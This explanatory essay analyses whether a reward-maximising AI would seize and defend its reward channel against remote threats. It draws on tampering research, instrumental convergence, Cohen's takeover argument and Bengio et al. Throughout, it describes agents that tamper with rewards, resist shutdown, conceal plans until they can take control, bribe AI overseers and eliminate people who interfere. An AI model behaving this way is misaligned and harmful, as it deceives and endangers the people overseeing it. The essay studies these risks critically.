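# Would a reward-maximising AI take extreme precautions to protect its reward signal?

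## What is a reward channel, and what is a remote threat to it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a machine learns from a score, called the reward. After the machine acts, it receives a reward, and a learning rule adjusts its behaviour to make later rewards higher. Engineers have used this method to train game-playing programs, robots and, more recently, language models. The reward reaches the machine through sensors, wires and code, which can fail. A machine that chose its actions for the sake of reward would therefore have a reason to protect them.

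People disagree about how strong a reason a reward-maximising AI has to protect its reward signal. On one view, it would guard against almost anything that could ever cut off the signal, including an asteroid, a stray cosmic ray or a rival that may never appear. Judging that view requires defining some terms first.

### Reward over time

The agent is whatever makes the choices, and everything else is its environment. At each time step, the agent receives an observation and picks an action. One step later, it receives a new observation and a reward, which is a single number. A robot vacuum cleaner might observe its position and the dirt nearby, choose a direction, and receive a reward of 1 for each patch it cleans.

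The agent aims at a total, so it may accept a poor reward now for better ones later. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use the plainest version: the agent maximises the expected sum of all the rewards it receives over an episode of fixed length. "Expected" means averaged over the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The number of steps that count is the horizon. The textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents* gives the other common version, in which the agent maximises discounted reward:

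total = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 counts for about 0.35 if it comes ten steps later and about 0.00003 if it comes a hundred steps later.

Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 per step where it stands. It could instead move for two steps, earning nothing, and then earn 1.5 per step until the episode ends.

| Horizon | Discount factor | Total if it stays | Total if it moves |
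|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | none | 10 | 12 |
| 5 steps | none | 5 | 4.5 |
| 10 steps | 0.9 | 6.51 | 6.92 |
| 10 steps | 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.75 |

The two spots give the same rewards throughout, yet a short horizon or a heavy discount is enough to keep the robot where it is. Uncertainty can also keep it there. If there is a one-in-five chance that the new spot gives no reward, the expected reward from moving in the top row falls from 12 to 0.8 × 12 = 9.6, which is less than the reward from staying. A precaution is like the move in that the agent gives up reward early and gains reward later, if at all.

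### From a person's judgement to a memory cell

In the mathematics of reinforcement learning, reward is an input the agent receives from its environment. By convention, whatever computes the reward counts as part of the environment, even if it sits inside the robot's casing, on the assumption that the agent cannot alter it at will. In a real machine, only good engineering guarantees that assumption.

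The owner of a household robot might score its work with a button. The owner looks at the kitchen floor, decides it is clean, and presses the button. The button closes a circuit, a wire carries the pulse, a program turns the pulse into the number 1 and writes it to a memory cell, and the robot's decision-making software reads the cell. The reward channel is the whole path from the owner's judgement to the cell.

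Every link in the reward channel can fail. The owner can fall ill or move away. The button can jam, a mouse can chew through the wire, a careless update can put a bug in the program, and a cosmic ray can flip a bit in the memory. Someone, possibly the robot itself, can also take over any link on purpose. The robot could deceive or threaten the owner, tape the button down, splice a battery into the wire, rewrite the program, or write any value into the memory cell.

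*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) models the reward channel as a function d. A judge looks at the state of the world and emits an "inner reward", and the agent receives only an "observed reward", which is d applied to the inner reward. In a healthy channel, d changes nothing. If a chess agent has altered its sensor so that it always reports a win, d returns 1 whatever happened on the board. The notation also covers accidents such as a cut wire, where d returns 0 whatever the inner reward is.

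Reward tampering, or wireheading, is gaining reward by interfering with the channel. The older term, wireheading, recalls 1950s experiments in which rats with an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre pressed a lever to stimulate it and forgot to eat and sleep. Everitt and colleagues distinguish two ways of tampering. An agent can change the function that computes the reward, for instance by writing its own software update with the reward fixed at the maximum, or it can corrupt the information that goes into the function. They exclude gaming, where an agent exploits a loophole in a badly written reward function without interfering with the channel. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, use a broader term, reward hacking, for any easy solution that maximises the formal objective but perverts its intent. One of their examples is an office-cleaning robot,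 rewarded when there are no messes, that disables its own vision so that it finds none. This is also tampering under the narrower definition, because the robot corrupts the input.

### Reward, utility and training

The argument about extreme precautions depends on distinguishing between three things that are easy to confuse: an agent that maximises reward, an agent that maximises utility, and a system that engineers trained with reward.

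Imagine a robot with a one-million-pixel camera. Its reward at each step is the number of blue pixels in the picture. It has a pot of blue paint and a small blue screen. Painting the wall in front of it would turn 300,000 pixels blue, while holding the screen against the lens would turn all million blue. If the robot is a reward maximiser, it holds up the screen. This isn't a mistake, because its only goal is to maximise the number of blue pixels in the picture.

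A robot with the same body could instead aim for as much blue surface in the world as possible. This robot is a utility maximiser. It judges outcomes by a function of the state of the world, and uses the camera only to find out what that state is. It therefore paints the wall, which adds perhaps twenty square metres of blue, rather than holding up the screen, which adds none and blocks its view.

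Everitt and Hutter write the two designs as rules for valuing an action a:

- reward agent: V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · B(r | s) · r, summed over states s and rewards r
- utility agent: V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · u(s), summed over states s

B stands for the agent's own probabilities that the action will lead to state s and that state s will produce reward r. The reward r does not appear in the second rule, so a utility agent gains nothing by faking it. A footnote compares the two agents using the philosopher Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that supplies perfect, pleasant delusions. A reward agent would enter the machine, but a utility agent would not.

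The wording of the utility function matters a great deal, though. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro described a chess robot with an internal register that counts its wins. If the robot is told to make the number in the register as large as possible, it can increment the register without playing chess. Formally that robot has a utility function, but the function refers to part of its own scoring apparatus, so in practice it behaves like the robot with the blue screen. Writing a function that refers to the right thing is hard, because the designer has to state it in terms of the agent's internal picture of the world, which in a neural network may be unreadable. Reward requires only a judge who can recognise good work, which largely explains why people use it.

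Training with reward does not necessarily produce a reward maximiser. In ordinary practice, the training algorithm uses reward to adjust a network's internal numbers. The result is a program that scored well, but it may contain nothing that corresponds to "get reward". A robot rewarded for blue pixels in rooms without screens might have learned only to roll towards blue walls, and might roll past a blue screen. The term "RL agent" can obscure this difference. Everitt and colleagues use it for anything that optimises a cumulative reward signal, which makes such agents reward maximisers by definition, while many engineers would use it for anything that reinforcement learning has produced. What trained systems aim at is an empirical question. The argument for extreme precautions starts with a reward maximiser in the strict sense.

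### Means that suit almost any end

The idea that an artificial agent would protect itself comes from a more general thesis, instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different final goals will pursue some of the same means. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), an early statement of the thesis, lists "drives" that Omohundro expected in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design, and defines them as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". The published version (Omohundro, 2008) opens with the example of a chess-playing robot. He argued that, without special precautions by its designers, the robot will resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety.

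A robot can't play chess while it is off, so a robot that values playing chess gives a very low rank to futures in which it is off and picks actions that keep it on. Omohundro later wrote, in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble understanding this argument.

In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro extended this reasoning from people who might switch a system off to damage of any kind, whether or not anyone intends it. He expected such systems to harden themselves physically and to store their data redundantly, with error detection. Because damage is usually local, they would also spread their data and copies of themselves over distant places. Well-run data centres already do much of this, and none of these precautions is extreme in itself. The problem, if there is one, is that a system has no obvious point at which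 to stop adding them.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the thesis and stated it more carefully in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that some things would raise the chance of an agent's goal being realised for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological tug. Filing a tax return, for example, serves many human goals, but nobody has a drive to do it. He saw self-preservation the same way. Even an agent that places no value on its own survival has a reason to survive if its goal extends into the future and it could help achieve that goal by surviving. Bostrom added that for software that can copy itself, keeping any one physical copy running may matter very little.

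Resource acquisition is Bostrom's other main example, and the closest to the subject here. He thought that an agent with modest aims would not necessarily stop once it had enough. Even a superintelligence (an agent whose reasoning far exceeds any human's) that cared only about one small region of space could use matter from elsewhere to build better defences around it. If getting more resources took less and less effort, this adding of safeguards "might well continue indefinitely", even with steeply declining returns. In a footnote he imagined an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep recounting them, since each check removes a little more doubt.

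Both examples are conditional. The paperclip agent keeps checking only as long as no other action has higher expected utility, which means checking must not sacrifice anything it cares about. Bostrom also granted that an agent without an easy way to expand, or one with competitors of similar strength, may find the investment not worth making. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow points out that something can be useful to have without being rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help most people with most of their projects, but most people sensibly do not try to get it, given the time it would take and the odds of failure. If an agent's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources defeats the purpose.

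Omohundro's chess robot and Bostrom's paperclip maker would protect themselves even if they weren't reward maximisers, but an AI's goal affects what it protects. A robot that values blue surfaces would look after its camera as one tool among others, and could neglect a reward wire. A reward maximiser would protect its reward channel because every future reward has to pass through it.

### Remote threats

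Some threats to a reward channel are near and likely, such as an owner reaching for the off switch or a battery at two per cent. An agent that guards against these behaves much as a sensible person would, and the debate is not about them.

A remote threat is a possible cause of losing the channel that is very improbable, or far off in time or space. These three kinds of remoteness affect the agent's calculations differently. Improbability reduces the expected loss in proportion, so a one-in-a-billion chance of losing everything counts a billionth as much as the certainty of losing it. Delay matters only through the discount factor and the horizon. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward a thousand steps away counts for about 0.00004 of the same reward now, and a threat to it counts for correspondingly little. If the agent does not discount and its horizon reaches that far, the reward counts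 in full, and a threat a thousand steps away is as bad as one tomorrow. Distance in space matters only indirectly. A hostile machine in another galaxy matters less than one next door because it is less likely to arrive or will take longer, though its distance may also make it harder to counter.

A precaution is any action that lowers the chance of losing the channel but requires the agent to give up reward, or resources it could have turned into reward or into protection against more likely dangers. Without this requirement, the question would be too easy, because an agent with nothing better to do will take any safeguard that helps at all, as the paperclip counter does. Suppose the hazard, the probability that the channel fails in a given step, is already one in a billion. A precaution would halve it, but would use up something the agent could have spent on gaining reward in other ways.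 The question is whether a reward maximiser would take that precaution.

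## Why would a reward maximiser guard its reward channel?

Any reward maximiser that can still receive reward in the future has a reason to keep its reward channel working. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) make the stronger claim that a capable one would take over the channel and then defend it against everybody, including the people who built it. Their argument concerns an idealised agent that has to work out its goal from its observations. Michael Cohen, then a doctoral student at Oxford, went through the argument one assumption at a time in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea.

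### The box and the camera

Suppose a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be. The box is never wrong, so the designers don't have the usual problem of rewarding the wrong thing. They point a camera at the box, and a program reads the number from the image and gives it to the agent as its reward. The agent isn't told how the world works, so it has to learn from experience which actions raise the number.

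After a while the agent has a long record of actions and rewards, which at least two models can explain. In the box model, reward is the number the box displays. In the camera model, it is the number the camera captures. Cohen calls these the distal and proximal models, because the box is further from the agent's computation than the camera is. As long as nothing has come between the box and the camera, both models predict the same reward for every step so far, so the agent can't tell from its record which is correct.

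The two models imply different actions, though. If the box model is right, the agent can get a steady reward of 1 only by making the world as good as it can be, whereas if the camera model is right, it only needs to show the camera a sheet of paper with a 1 written on it. The agent can test this by holding such a sheet in front of the lens while the box shows, say, 0.6. It receives a reward of 1, which is impossible on the box model.

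Any experiment that separates the box from the camera will count against the idea that the box's number determines the reward, because the agent receives the number the program reads from the picture, whatever the designers intended. Cohen and colleagues describe the problem in terms of a message and the thing it refers to. People send a large reward to indicate that something in the world is satisfactory, and leave the agent to work out what. The agent may conclude that sending the reward was itself the satisfactory thing, and "no observation can refute that".

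One of the podcast's hosts suggested that the trainers could occasionally hold up a sheet of paper and press a button that marks the resulting reward as invalid, to teach the agent that paper doesn't count. Cohen replied that this refutes only the simplest camera model. The new data also fit a model in which reward is what the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button, and an agent that accepts this model still does better by covering the lens than by improving the world. The button does make the camera model slightly more complicated. Cohen allowed that enough such interventions might lead an agent to dismiss the camera model from the start, and said he would like people to find out whether they would.

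Whether the paper test is worthwhile depends on how likely the camera model seems and how long the agent will have to use the answer. Suppose the box has settled at 0.6 and the agent loses one whole step's reward by arranging the paper. If the camera model is right, the agent then gains 0.4 at every later step.

| Probability the agent gives the camera model | Steps left after the test | Expected gain | Cost | Worth testing? |
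|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4 | 0.016 | 0.6 | no |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 4 | 0.6 | yes |
| 1 in a billion | 1,000 | 0.0000004 | 0.6 | no |
| 1 in a billion | 10 billion | 4 | 0.6 | yes |

So a far-sighted agent may test an idea it considers very unlikely, while a short-sighted one ignores an idea it takes fairly seriously.

### The six assumptions

Cohen's argument has six assumptions. The first four are meant to show that the agent will run the test and act on the result, and the last two that people won't be able to stop it.

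1. The agent is at least as good as a human at forming hypotheses about where its reward comes from. Cohen's illustration is an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another, fifty rounds of each, and has to guess early on what scores points. Without this assumption, the camera model might never occur to the agent. A program that does one narrow task by trained habit may never need a model of where its reward comes from.

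2. The agent plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information. Without this, it could entertain both models indefinitely and never test them. Cohen expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce rational planners, but he has himself designed an agent that violates the assumption, so it is not a given.

3. The agent does not start out with an overwhelming bias towards the box model. This fails for a chess program, in Cohen's view. "I get reward when I win" is far simpler than a story about planet Earth, a computer on it and a simulated chess game, so a rational chess player would spend no time on the difference. (It would also have trouble experimenting with nothing but pawn moves.) The assumption becomes more plausible for an agent whose work requires it to understand cameras and computers anyway.

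4. The test is cheap compared with what the agent could gain from it. This fails for an agent that counts only the next few rewards, as in the top row of the table. Cohen considers it very likely to hold for a far-sighted agent, because a brilliant agent with many possible actions can usually think of a cheap experiment.

5. Some course of action open to the agent would let it gain enough power to secure its reward. This fails if the agent is sealed off and none of its actions can affect anything outside. Such an agent would have the same reason to take control, and no means.

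6. An advanced agent is likely to beat a less capable opponent in any contest that it is possible to win. Without this, people might be able to stop the agent, and an agent that expects people to stop it has a reason to behave.

Cohen told the Hear This Idea podcast that the argument pushes uncertainty about the future into the assumptions, which is a fair description. Someone who thinks advanced agents will all be short-sighted can reject the conclusion by rejecting assumption 4, which makes it clear where the disagreement is.

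The argument relies on Assumption 1 for more than its wording suggests, though. An agent could be excellent at working out where its reward comes from and still choose its actions for some other reason, which is a common objection to applying the argument to trained systems. The objection doesn't apply to a strict reward maximiser, which by definition chooses its actions to maximise reward.

The paper test is less important than it looks, because the camera model accurately describes the machine. An agent that had read a description of its own hardware would already give that model a high probability, and could skip the test.

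### From control to defence

Guarding the reward channel is not one of the six assumptions. An agent that has learned to hold a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of its camera can get maximum reward, and in principle it could just keep doing that until somebody took the paper away. Cohen's interviewers similarly asked why an agent that can hack its way to a reward of 1 by changing a memory cell would go to the much greater trouble of taking over the world.

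He answered that hacking alone is a bad plan for an agent that wants reward for a long time, because its owners would notice and switch it off. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the agent has 1,000 steps ahead of it, earns a reward of 0.6 per step by honest work, and can raise this to 1 by tampering. Nobody interferes with the agent while it works honestly, but once it tampers, there is a one-in-ten chance at each step that somebody shuts it down for good.

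- Honest work for 1,000 steps: 600
- Tampering without protection: about 10
- Tampering with perfect protection: 1,000

Undefended tampering is by far the worst of these options. It beats honest work only if the hazard is below roughly one in 900 per step. An agent should therefore either leave the channel alone or take it over and keep everyone else away from it. The University of Oxford's public summary of the research, *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, gives the example of an agent that is rewarded when its camera detects a human smile. The agent glues a photograph of a smiling person to the camera, and might then eliminate anyone who could peel it off.

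An agent that controls its reward has strong reason to defend that control only under two conditions. The first is that it cares about later reward. If the same agent has a discount factor of 0.5 and runs indefinitely, honest work is worth 1.2, tampering without protection about 1.82, and tampering with perfect protection 2. The agent still tampers straight away if it knows how, but it would give up at most 0.18 of reward for perfect safety, whereas the patient agent would have given up 990. Short-sightedness therefore removes most of the reason to guard the reward channel. It also makes the agent less likely to discover how to tamper, because experimenting sacrifices a larger share of the reward it values, but it doesn't make the agent more honest once it knows how.

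One host wondered whether the problem came from adding up rewards, and Cohen replied that an agent maximising its average reward over a long future would behave in much the same way. That seems right, since a long-run average gets close to 1 only if the reward channel lasts.

The agent must also recognise that the channel can be lost, and whether even a very intelligent agent does so depends on how it evaluates its actions. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies settings where a human or another part of the environment can override the agent's actions. It finds that the agent's behaviour depends on the training objective, and that some standard agents may completely ignore the possibility of being overridden. Such an agent has no reason to disable the override, however much it cares about the future, because it doesn't consider the override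 when estimating the value of its actions. Losing the reward channel differs from having an action overridden, so the finding doesn't carry over directly, but it does show that a learning agent need not account for every way people can interfere with it.

Another host questioned what the box and the camera contribute. If the agent defends itself because somebody might interfere later, he said, an agent that wanted exactly the right thing would do the same. Cohen partly agreed, saying that an agent convinced of the box model might well seek power to make sure that everything went well. But by assumption, he said, it would use that power to improve the world, since that is what the box measures.

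He then changed the example to a person who types in how satisfied they are. An agent that thinks its reward comes from the person's satisfaction has a reason not to take over the world, because the person might not like it. It would have no such reason if it thought its reward came from whatever arrives from the keyboard. So the agent's motive to guard comes from caring about a future in which things can go wrong. The box-and-camera argument explains why it would defend a camera or a keyboard, and why it would count its owners among the dangers.

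### Agents with nothing to lose

An earlier paper, Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), separates control from defence more cleanly. It first gives its agents complete control over what they observe and no way to die, and then makes them mortal. The agents are variants of AIXI, Hutter's mathematical ideal of a learning agent. AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing its observations, gives more weight to shorter programs, and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. No real computer could run it, but theorists use it to study what unlimited learning and planning would lead to. According to the wiki article *Delusion Box*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel.

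Ring and Orseau's delusion box is any mechanism that lets an agent alter its own observations before it receives them. At each step the agent outputs an ordinary action and a small program, and the box runs that program on whatever comes back from the world. It works like Everitt and Hutter's function d, except that the agent writes d itself. At the start, the box passes everything through unchanged.

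They compared four agents, which differ in what they count as success:

- The reinforcement-learning agent adds up its rewards over a fixed number of coming steps.
- The goal-seeking agent scores 1, once, when its observations match its goal, and each step of delay halves the value.
- The prediction-seeking agent scores 1 for every observation it predicts correctly.
- The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can.

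The reinforcement-learning agent sets its reward to 1 and leaves it there. Ring and Orseau work out how sure it has to be that the delusion box exists. Let P be that probability, and let r̄ be the average reward the agent expects if it has a box and doesn't use it. Using the box is then worth more than P per step. Leaving it alone is worth less than P·r̄ + (1 − P), which generously assumes that a world with no delusion box would pay the full reward of 1. Using the box is therefore certainly better once

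P > 1 / (2 − r̄).

An agent that earns a reward of 0.6 honestly will start using the box by the time it is about 71% sure that the box exists. An agent that earns 0.9 honestly will start by the time it is about 91% sure. The higher its honest reward, the more certain the agent needs to be before it switches to the box.

The goal-seeking agent also uses the box, because it can fake the observations that count as success sooner than it could bring them about. The prediction-seeking agent uses it to feed itself monotonous observations. Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids relying on the box, since it can't learn anything about the world from a program it wrote itself.

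None of the agents described so far guards anything. Ring and Orseau point out that the agents are immortal and "have nothing to lose by using the delusion box". So complete control over reward does not by itself lead an agent to defend that control.

The second half of the paper places the agent's program inside the environment, which can read and rewrite it. It then compares the reinforcement-learning agent with a survival agent, which scores 1 at each step if its program is still the original and 0 if it isn't. In a simple case, either the reinforcement-learning agent's program stays as it is, or the environment replaces it with a "simpleton" that repeats the same action for ever and sets the delusion box to output zero. While its program is intact, the best the agent can do is set its own reward to 1, and it does. After a replacement, the reward is 0. Its reward is therefore 1 in exactly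 those steps where the survival agent would score 1. Since the two agents also look equally far ahead, they behave identically, and the task the designers had in mind plays no part in the agent's choices.

Ring and Orseau's argument is the closest thing in the literature to a derivation of guarding, but it covers only an optimal agent that already knows its environment completely, in a case with only two possible programs. They think it reasonable to expect a learning agent to converge on the same behaviour. They present most of their results as "statements" with supporting "arguments" rather than as theorems with proofs.

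The agent also has no better use for its effort. Once the delusion box supplies the maximum reward of 1 at every step, the agent can only improve the chance that the reward continues. Bostrom's paperclip maker was in the same position when it kept recounting its paperclips because it had no better use for its effort. In an article for The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter go further and claim that such an agent would want all usable energy for its defences, but Ring and Orseau's result doesn't show how much energy the agent would want.

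The paper notes in passing that the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to overwrite what they see to fool themselves, which leaves them blind to danger. The problem is worse for the prediction-seeking agent, because it has to make prediction errors while it learns enough about the world to survive. The reinforcement-learning agent only has to overwrite the reward, so it can still see danger. The University of Oxford summary contrasts the agent with a heroin addict in the same way, because the agent can be hooked on its own sensor and still plan as well as ever.

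Guarding can also mean avoiding an action. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes the survival agent's program for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action. After enough deletions, the agent never takes that action again, so it never finds out if the action becomes harmless.

### Guarding a channel it has not yet taken

In the cases so far, the agent has already tampered or can do so at once. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that the prospect of tampering later is enough to change how an agent behaves now. The claim that tampering is optimal rests on co-author Michael Cohen's 2022 paper, so their argument extends the earlier one and isn't independent support for it.

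They compare a reward maximiser to a trained bear. A trainer can teach a cub tricks by handing it fish, but once the cub grows into an adult grizzly and realises it can take the fish from the trainer, it loses interest in the tricks. Similarly, a computer stores an AI system's reward in some memory location, and a system that understood this could reinterpret its training history. Whatever the task had been, each success came with a high number in that location. Writing the number there directly would earn high reward at every step, even when the system couldn't do what people asked.

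The system would also see that people might notice, so Bengio and colleagues expect it to wait and hide its intentions until it has a workable plan for taking control. In the meantime, it has a reason to stay in operation and gather power. It might do its assigned work only to avoid suspicion, since the reward from honest work is small compared with what it expects later.

The claim about self-preservation needs qualifying, because an honest reward maximiser also has a reason to stay in operation. The agent with 1,000 steps ahead of it, earning 0.6 per step, loses 600 if somebody switches it off now. If it comes to think it has a one-in-ten chance of being able to tamper safely from step 101 onwards, its expected loss rises to 636, only 6% more.

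The prospect matters far more if the owners plan to retire the agent after 100 steps. Honest work is then worth only 60, while a one-in-ten chance of escaping retirement and collecting 900 is worth 90. Most of what the agent stands to gain depends on a plan that its owners would stop if they knew about it, so it has a reason to conceal the plan. An honest agent has comparatively little to hide, because its reward goes up when its owners are pleased with its work.

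The argument again requires a patient agent, one that gives weight to distant rewards. Bengio and colleagues say at one point that training maximises the sum of rewards until the end of time, and at another that the rewards are discounted. These objectives describe very different agents. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward 100 steps away has almost no value, so no plausible takeover would be worth waiting for.

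They also describe the assumptions under which tampering is optimal as mild, which seems too generous, since they include the possibility of taking over the world. They acknowledge that a system that has never tampered during training would need a strong understanding of computing and machine learning to foresee that tampering would work. They think such understanding is likely, because AI companies are deliberately trying to build systems that are good at AI research.

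### Locks, weaker agents and rivals

The podcast hosts raised several further objections, and Cohen's answers vary in strength. The most practical objection was that engineers could make the channel hard to reach, with tamper-proof wires and a Faraday cage (a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals). Cohen said that his argument already treats tampering as very hard, since the agent has to take over the world to get away with it. A cage would make little difference to an agent that can do that, and it isn't what stops an agent that can't. This answer is reasonable for the extreme case, but it depends entirely on assumptions 5 and 6, and physical protection might still matter for an agent that is only just capable enough.

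Cohen doubted that less advanced agents would show a milder version of the problem. An agent too weak to win against humans would be switched off for doing anything that looked bad, so it does better by working honestly. On this view, the agent would keep behaving well until it was strong enough to win, rather than stealing small amounts of reward first and larger amounts later.

That makes the argument hard to check, because both Cohen and someone who rejects the argument would expect weaker systems to behave well. Real agents can misjudge their chances, so a weaker one might try something and fail. Such an attempt would be informative, but we can't tell from the argument how often to expect one.

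The last objection was that people would have other AI systems on their side, such as several agents somewhat more capable than humans overseeing one that is far more capable. Cohen replied that if the overseers are reward maximisers too, the strongest agent can offer them all maximum reward for ever in exchange for letting a helper program take control, and they have no reason to refuse. He thought two evenly matched agents would also do better by cooperating, because most of what protects one, such as a system for deflecting comets, protects the other.

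One host suggested giving a second agent the sole aim of thwarting the first, but Cohen thought this would be unstable. He compared it to two people shooting basketballs from opposite sides of the court and having the balls collide above the basket every time, which couldn't last because one of them would eventually pull a muscle.

Cohen conceded that taking over the world is very hard after the host pointed out that large groups of people have tried and failed. He added that if both agents have to work through people, the one that loses people's trust loses most of its influence.

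The offer works only on overseers that are far-sighted reward maximisers. An overseer that counts only the next few rewards, or that doesn't aim at reward at all, gains little or nothing from a promise of reward for ever. Even a reward maximiser would have to believe the promise. Keeping it would take very few of the stronger agent's resources, perhaps the upkeep of a few more memory cells. But the stronger agent would also have to leave other capable agents in existence, each with its own reward channel to protect. An agent that takes precautions against comets might reasonably see those agents as a bigger danger.

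## How much would it spend to remove a very small risk?

Cohen and Hutter think the agent would use all the energy it could get. In their article for The Conversation, the agent with the camera never stops trying to raise the probability that the camera will see a 1 for ever. They argue that more energy can always lower the risk of something damaging the camera, such as asteroids, cosmic rays or meddling humans. The agent would therefore compete with people for "every joule of usable energy on Earth" and put all of it into a fortress around the camera. The University of Oxford summary says the agent would "absolutely" use an extraordinary amount of energy just to guard against the remote possibility of a comet hitting its sensors.

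This conclusion depends both on extra energy always making the camera slightly safer and on the agent having no better use for that energy. If the agent could earn reward by using the energy another way, or if the building work was itself dangerous, it might build far less than a fortress.

A host of Hear This Idea suggested to Cohen that there must be some trade-off between protection and the resources it takes. Cohen questioned whether using those resources had any downside for the agent. People intuitively feel that using energy is bad, he said, but it's unclear how anyone would build that into an agent that simply picks actions to maximise reward. If such an agent could raise its probability of getting maximum reward for the next million years from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷, it would do so.

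That improvement removes 9 chances in 10 million of losing the reward. If a failure would come halfway through the million years on average, the agent would lose 500,000 years of reward, and 9 ten-millionths of that is 0.45 years. An agent that doesn't discount would therefore give up at most about five months of maximum reward for the improvement.

### The price of a hazard

A simple model shows how the price depends on the agent's patience. The model is only an illustration with invented numbers, and it doesn't come from the literature. The agent receives a reward of 1 at every step until its channel fails, and nothing after that. The channel works at the first step, and then fails with probability h (the hazard) at each step. The discount factor is γ. A reward t steps away has weight γᵗ, and the agent has a probability of (1 − h)ᵗ of still having a working channel by then. The expected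 total is

1 + γ(1 − h) + γ²(1 − h)² + … = 1 / (1 − γ(1 − h))

With a hazard of one in a million per step, the formula gives these totals:

| Discount factor | Total with no hazard | Total with the hazard | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 9.99991 | 0.00009 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 999 | 1 |
| 0.999999 | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| none | unlimited | 1,000,000 | unlimited |

The loss is the most reward the agent would give up to remove the hazard immediately. With a discount factor of 0.9, that is less than a ten-thousandth of a single step's reward. With 0.999 it is about one step's reward, and with 0.999999 it is half of the maximum total discounted reward the agent could get.

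The figures differ so much because a hazard works like an extra discount. An agent with a discount factor of 0.999 and no hazard values its future exactly as much as an agent that doesn't discount but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure at each step. So a hazard matters to an agent only if it isn't much smaller than 1 − γ, the rate at which the agent already discounts the future. A much smaller hazard mostly threatens rewards so distant that the agent gives them little weight.

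Without discounting, the expected total is 1/h. Cutting the hazard from one in a million to one in ten million raises the total from 1 million to 10 million. The next tenfold cut raises it to 100 million. Each cut removes a tenth as much risk as the one before but adds ten times as much to the total, so this agent has more to gain from the next cut as the risk gets smaller.

Such an agent would give up a great deal of reward to reduce a very small risk. Suppose it has a one-in-a-million chance of losing its reward channel at each step and can cut that to one in ten million, but it earns no reward and stays exposed to the old risk while it builds the protection. It breaks even if the work takes about 2.3 million steps, more than twice as long as the unprotected channel lasts on average. The agent then has a nine-in-ten chance of losing the channel before it finishes and never receiving another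 reward, but if it does finish, the channel will last ten times as long on average. Philosophers dispute whether a rational agent should let very large totals outweigh poor odds, but an agent that maximises undiscounted expected reward does so by definition.

If the agent doesn't discount but its episode ends at a fixed step T, a small hazard h per step reduces its expected reward by about hT²/2, as long as hT is well below 1. This is because the probability of a failure at some point is about hT, and a failure loses the agent about half the episode's reward on average. With a hazard of one in a million per step, the expected loss is 0.5 units of reward over 1,000 steps, 50 over 10,000 steps, and nearly 5,000 over 100,000 steps, so it grows about a hundredfold each time the episode becomes ten times as long. A threat that can't arrive until after step T doesn't reduce the agent's reward.

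The length of a step also matters, which is easy to forget when the discount factor is close to 1. If an agent acts once a second, a hazard of one in a million per step means that the channel fails about every twelve days on average. Now suppose the only threat is an asteroid with a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the channel each year. With a discount factor of 0.999999, the same agent would lose about 0.03 of one step's reward to that threat. It would accept free protection against the asteroid, but it wouldn't give up even a tenth of a second's reward for it. If each step lasted a day, the same discount factor would make the agent care about rewards thousands of years away.

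Nobody can say in advance how patient advanced agents will be. In his 2022 essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, a follow-up to his paper, Cohen says many people and organisations will plausibly want agents that plan over the long term.

### What a precaution costs the agent

Lost reward is the only downside a reward maximiser considers. Whether it stops adding precautions depends on what they do: reduce the reward it could have had, use up resources it has no other use for, or reduce safety by creating risks of their own.

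If a precaution means giving up reward, the agent stops adding protection when the next unit would lose more reward than it gains. Suppose the hazard starts at one in a million, and each unit of protection requires giving up 0.01 of a reward and divides the hazard by e (about 2.72).

| Discount factor | Units bought | Hazard when the agent stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 1 in a million |
| 0.999 | 4.6 | 1 in 100 million |
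| 0.999999 | 18.4 | 1 in 100 trillion |

The most patient of these agents looks a thousand times further ahead than the one in the middle row, but it buys only four times as much protection, because each unit is so effective. Patience matters more when protection is less effective. Suppose one unit halves the original hazard, two units cut it to a third, three to a quarter, and so on. The agent in the middle row then buys 9 units and the most patient agent buys almost 10,000. Even so, the most patient agent stops after spending about 100 out of a possible total of a million.

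A more intelligent agent would take more precautions before stopping. Cohen argues in his essay that the concept of cost "hides a search over a vast space", because saying that something costs a certain amount means that nobody can find a cheaper way to get it. He is discussing experiments, but an agent that is good at finding cheap experiments would presumably also be good at finding cheap protection. It would then buy more protection, but it would still have a reason to stop if the cost was above zero.

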